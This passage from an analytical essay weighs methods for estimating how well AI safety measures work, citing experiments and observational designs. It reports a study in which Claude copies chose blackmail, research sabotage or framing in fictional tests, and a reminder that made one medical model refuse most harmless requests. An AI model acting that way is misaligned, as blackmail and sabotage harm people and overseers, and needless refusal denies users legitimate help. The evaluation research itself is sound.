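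One such comparison would rarely show whether the correction works. In the example with an F of 5, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6, which is larger than the 1.5 gap between the uncorrected slope of −2.5 and the true slope of −4. The analyst could easily get an estimate of about −2.5 even if the correction works, or about −4 even if it doesn't.

Small models would allow a much larger test. Researchers could train several hundred, plant a tendency to misbehave in some of them, and reveal it only to the teams that choose the safeguards. Each team's computing budget could be set at random and used as the instrument. The test would show whether the method removes the bias when the instrument is randomly assigned and the teams behave somewhat like developers. It would not establish whether a real law or accident is a valid instrument.

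Some existing experiments could supply a known effect to check estimates against. The simplest is Nakao and Takemoto's trial of reminders to behave responsibly, which lowered the mean violation rate of the 17 least safe models by 5.5 percentage points and reduced the rate in 15 of them. An analyst who estimated the effect of similar reminders by comparing releases should get a similar answer for similar models. But a reminder is far weaker than most safeguards, and it can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which violation rates don't measure. One medical model's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

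Their other within-family comparison matched 14 models specialised for medicine with general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rates were 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 had lower rates than their counterparts, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.451). Matching removes much of the hidden risk that both models in a pair inherited from the same source. It doesn't isolate the effect of one ingredient of the fine-tuning, because each developer used its own data and methods. Most developers designed these to improve medical performance rather than safety, so the pairs can't validate an estimate for safety training. They could still cast doubt on an observational estimate that medical fine-tuning makes models much safer.

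The most relevant experiments come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then put each copy in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of data below are in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

| Data added to training | Rate of misaligned actions |
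|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 15% |
| A similar amount, with responses that reason about ethics | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |

In a separate comparison, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

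Every copy in the table started from the same model, so hidden risk can't explain these differences and the comparison doesn't need an instrument. The results also show how hard it would be to define D when comparing releases. Training on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas removed either 7 points or 19, depending on how Claude had written the responses. An analyst who recorded only the number of tokens would, even with a valid instrument, estimate an average effect over the varying quality of the data developers used.

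In the same experiments, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in broader automated audits that the training hadn't targeted. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results. Because some safety training changes behaviour in situations very different from those it covered, a placebo outcome is harder to find for training than for a narrow filter.

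An effect measured on one starting model may not apply to another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they warn that other companies' models may respond differently to their methods. Their results could be the experimental half of a LaLonde-style check for Anthropic. The observational half would need records of how much of each kind of data went into Anthropic's ordinary releases.

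### Using an experiment to identify the effect

An experiment can also provide the estimate itself, and observational data can then make it more precise. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* develops such a design for comparing language models when users choose their own model. Someone who likes short answers may pick a terse model and also rate it highly, so average ratings from usage logs are biased.

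The design uses a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a simulator that reruns every model on stored prompts. The experiment measures how people rate a given answer to a given prompt, and the simulator generates the answers each model would give. Averaging the ratings over a model's answers gives that model's value without using the logs.

In a test on news summaries with 2,000 log entries, the paper measured how much worse the recommended model was than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 20 experimental ratings, using the experiment alone lost 0.0170, while the best method that used the logs lost 0.0128. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone lost 0.0121 and the logs no longer helped. (The summaries were real, but the paper constructed the logs and the experiment by resampling them.)

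Combining confounded data with an experiment seems safer than using a control function with a doubtful instrument, provided that the experiment determines how much weight the observational data get. Suppose an experiment estimates a safeguard's effect at −4 with a standard error of 1.5, and a comparison of releases estimates it at −5 with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting the two estimates by precision alone puts 90% of the weight on the comparison and produces an estimate of −4.9, even if the −5 came from an invalid instrument.

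To test a safety filter, someone with access to it could run the same prompts with the filter on and off and have people judge a random sample of the answers. Safety training is harder to test, because only the developer can produce the retrained versions for the simulator to run. The design also assumes a single prompt and a single answer, so it would not cover an agent that works with a user over many steps. The user's hidden preferences could then affect the model's later outputs as well as the ratings.

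*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), by a Google researcher, proposes a method that needs neither an instrument nor an experiment. It compares people who use the same version of a model for different tasks. If an update improves coding more than writing, programmers experience a bigger improvement than novelists. The method measures each person's mix of tasks before the later updates, then tests whether people who got more improvement used the product more. It assumes that, among people with the same version and similar recorded characteristics, the mix of tasks is unrelated to other causes of engagement.

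On synthetic data for 100,000 users, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect, and roughly all of it after a correction for errors in measuring people's tasks. Because Tribbia generated the data, this is a better test of whether the calculation works than of whether the assumption holds.

A safety version might compare types of harmful requests within one release, such as biological and financial ones, when a safeguard covers one more than the other. That would cancel out the effect of any hidden risk that affects both equally. But developers choose which harms to cover partly based on private test results, so this comparison would bring back the original bias.
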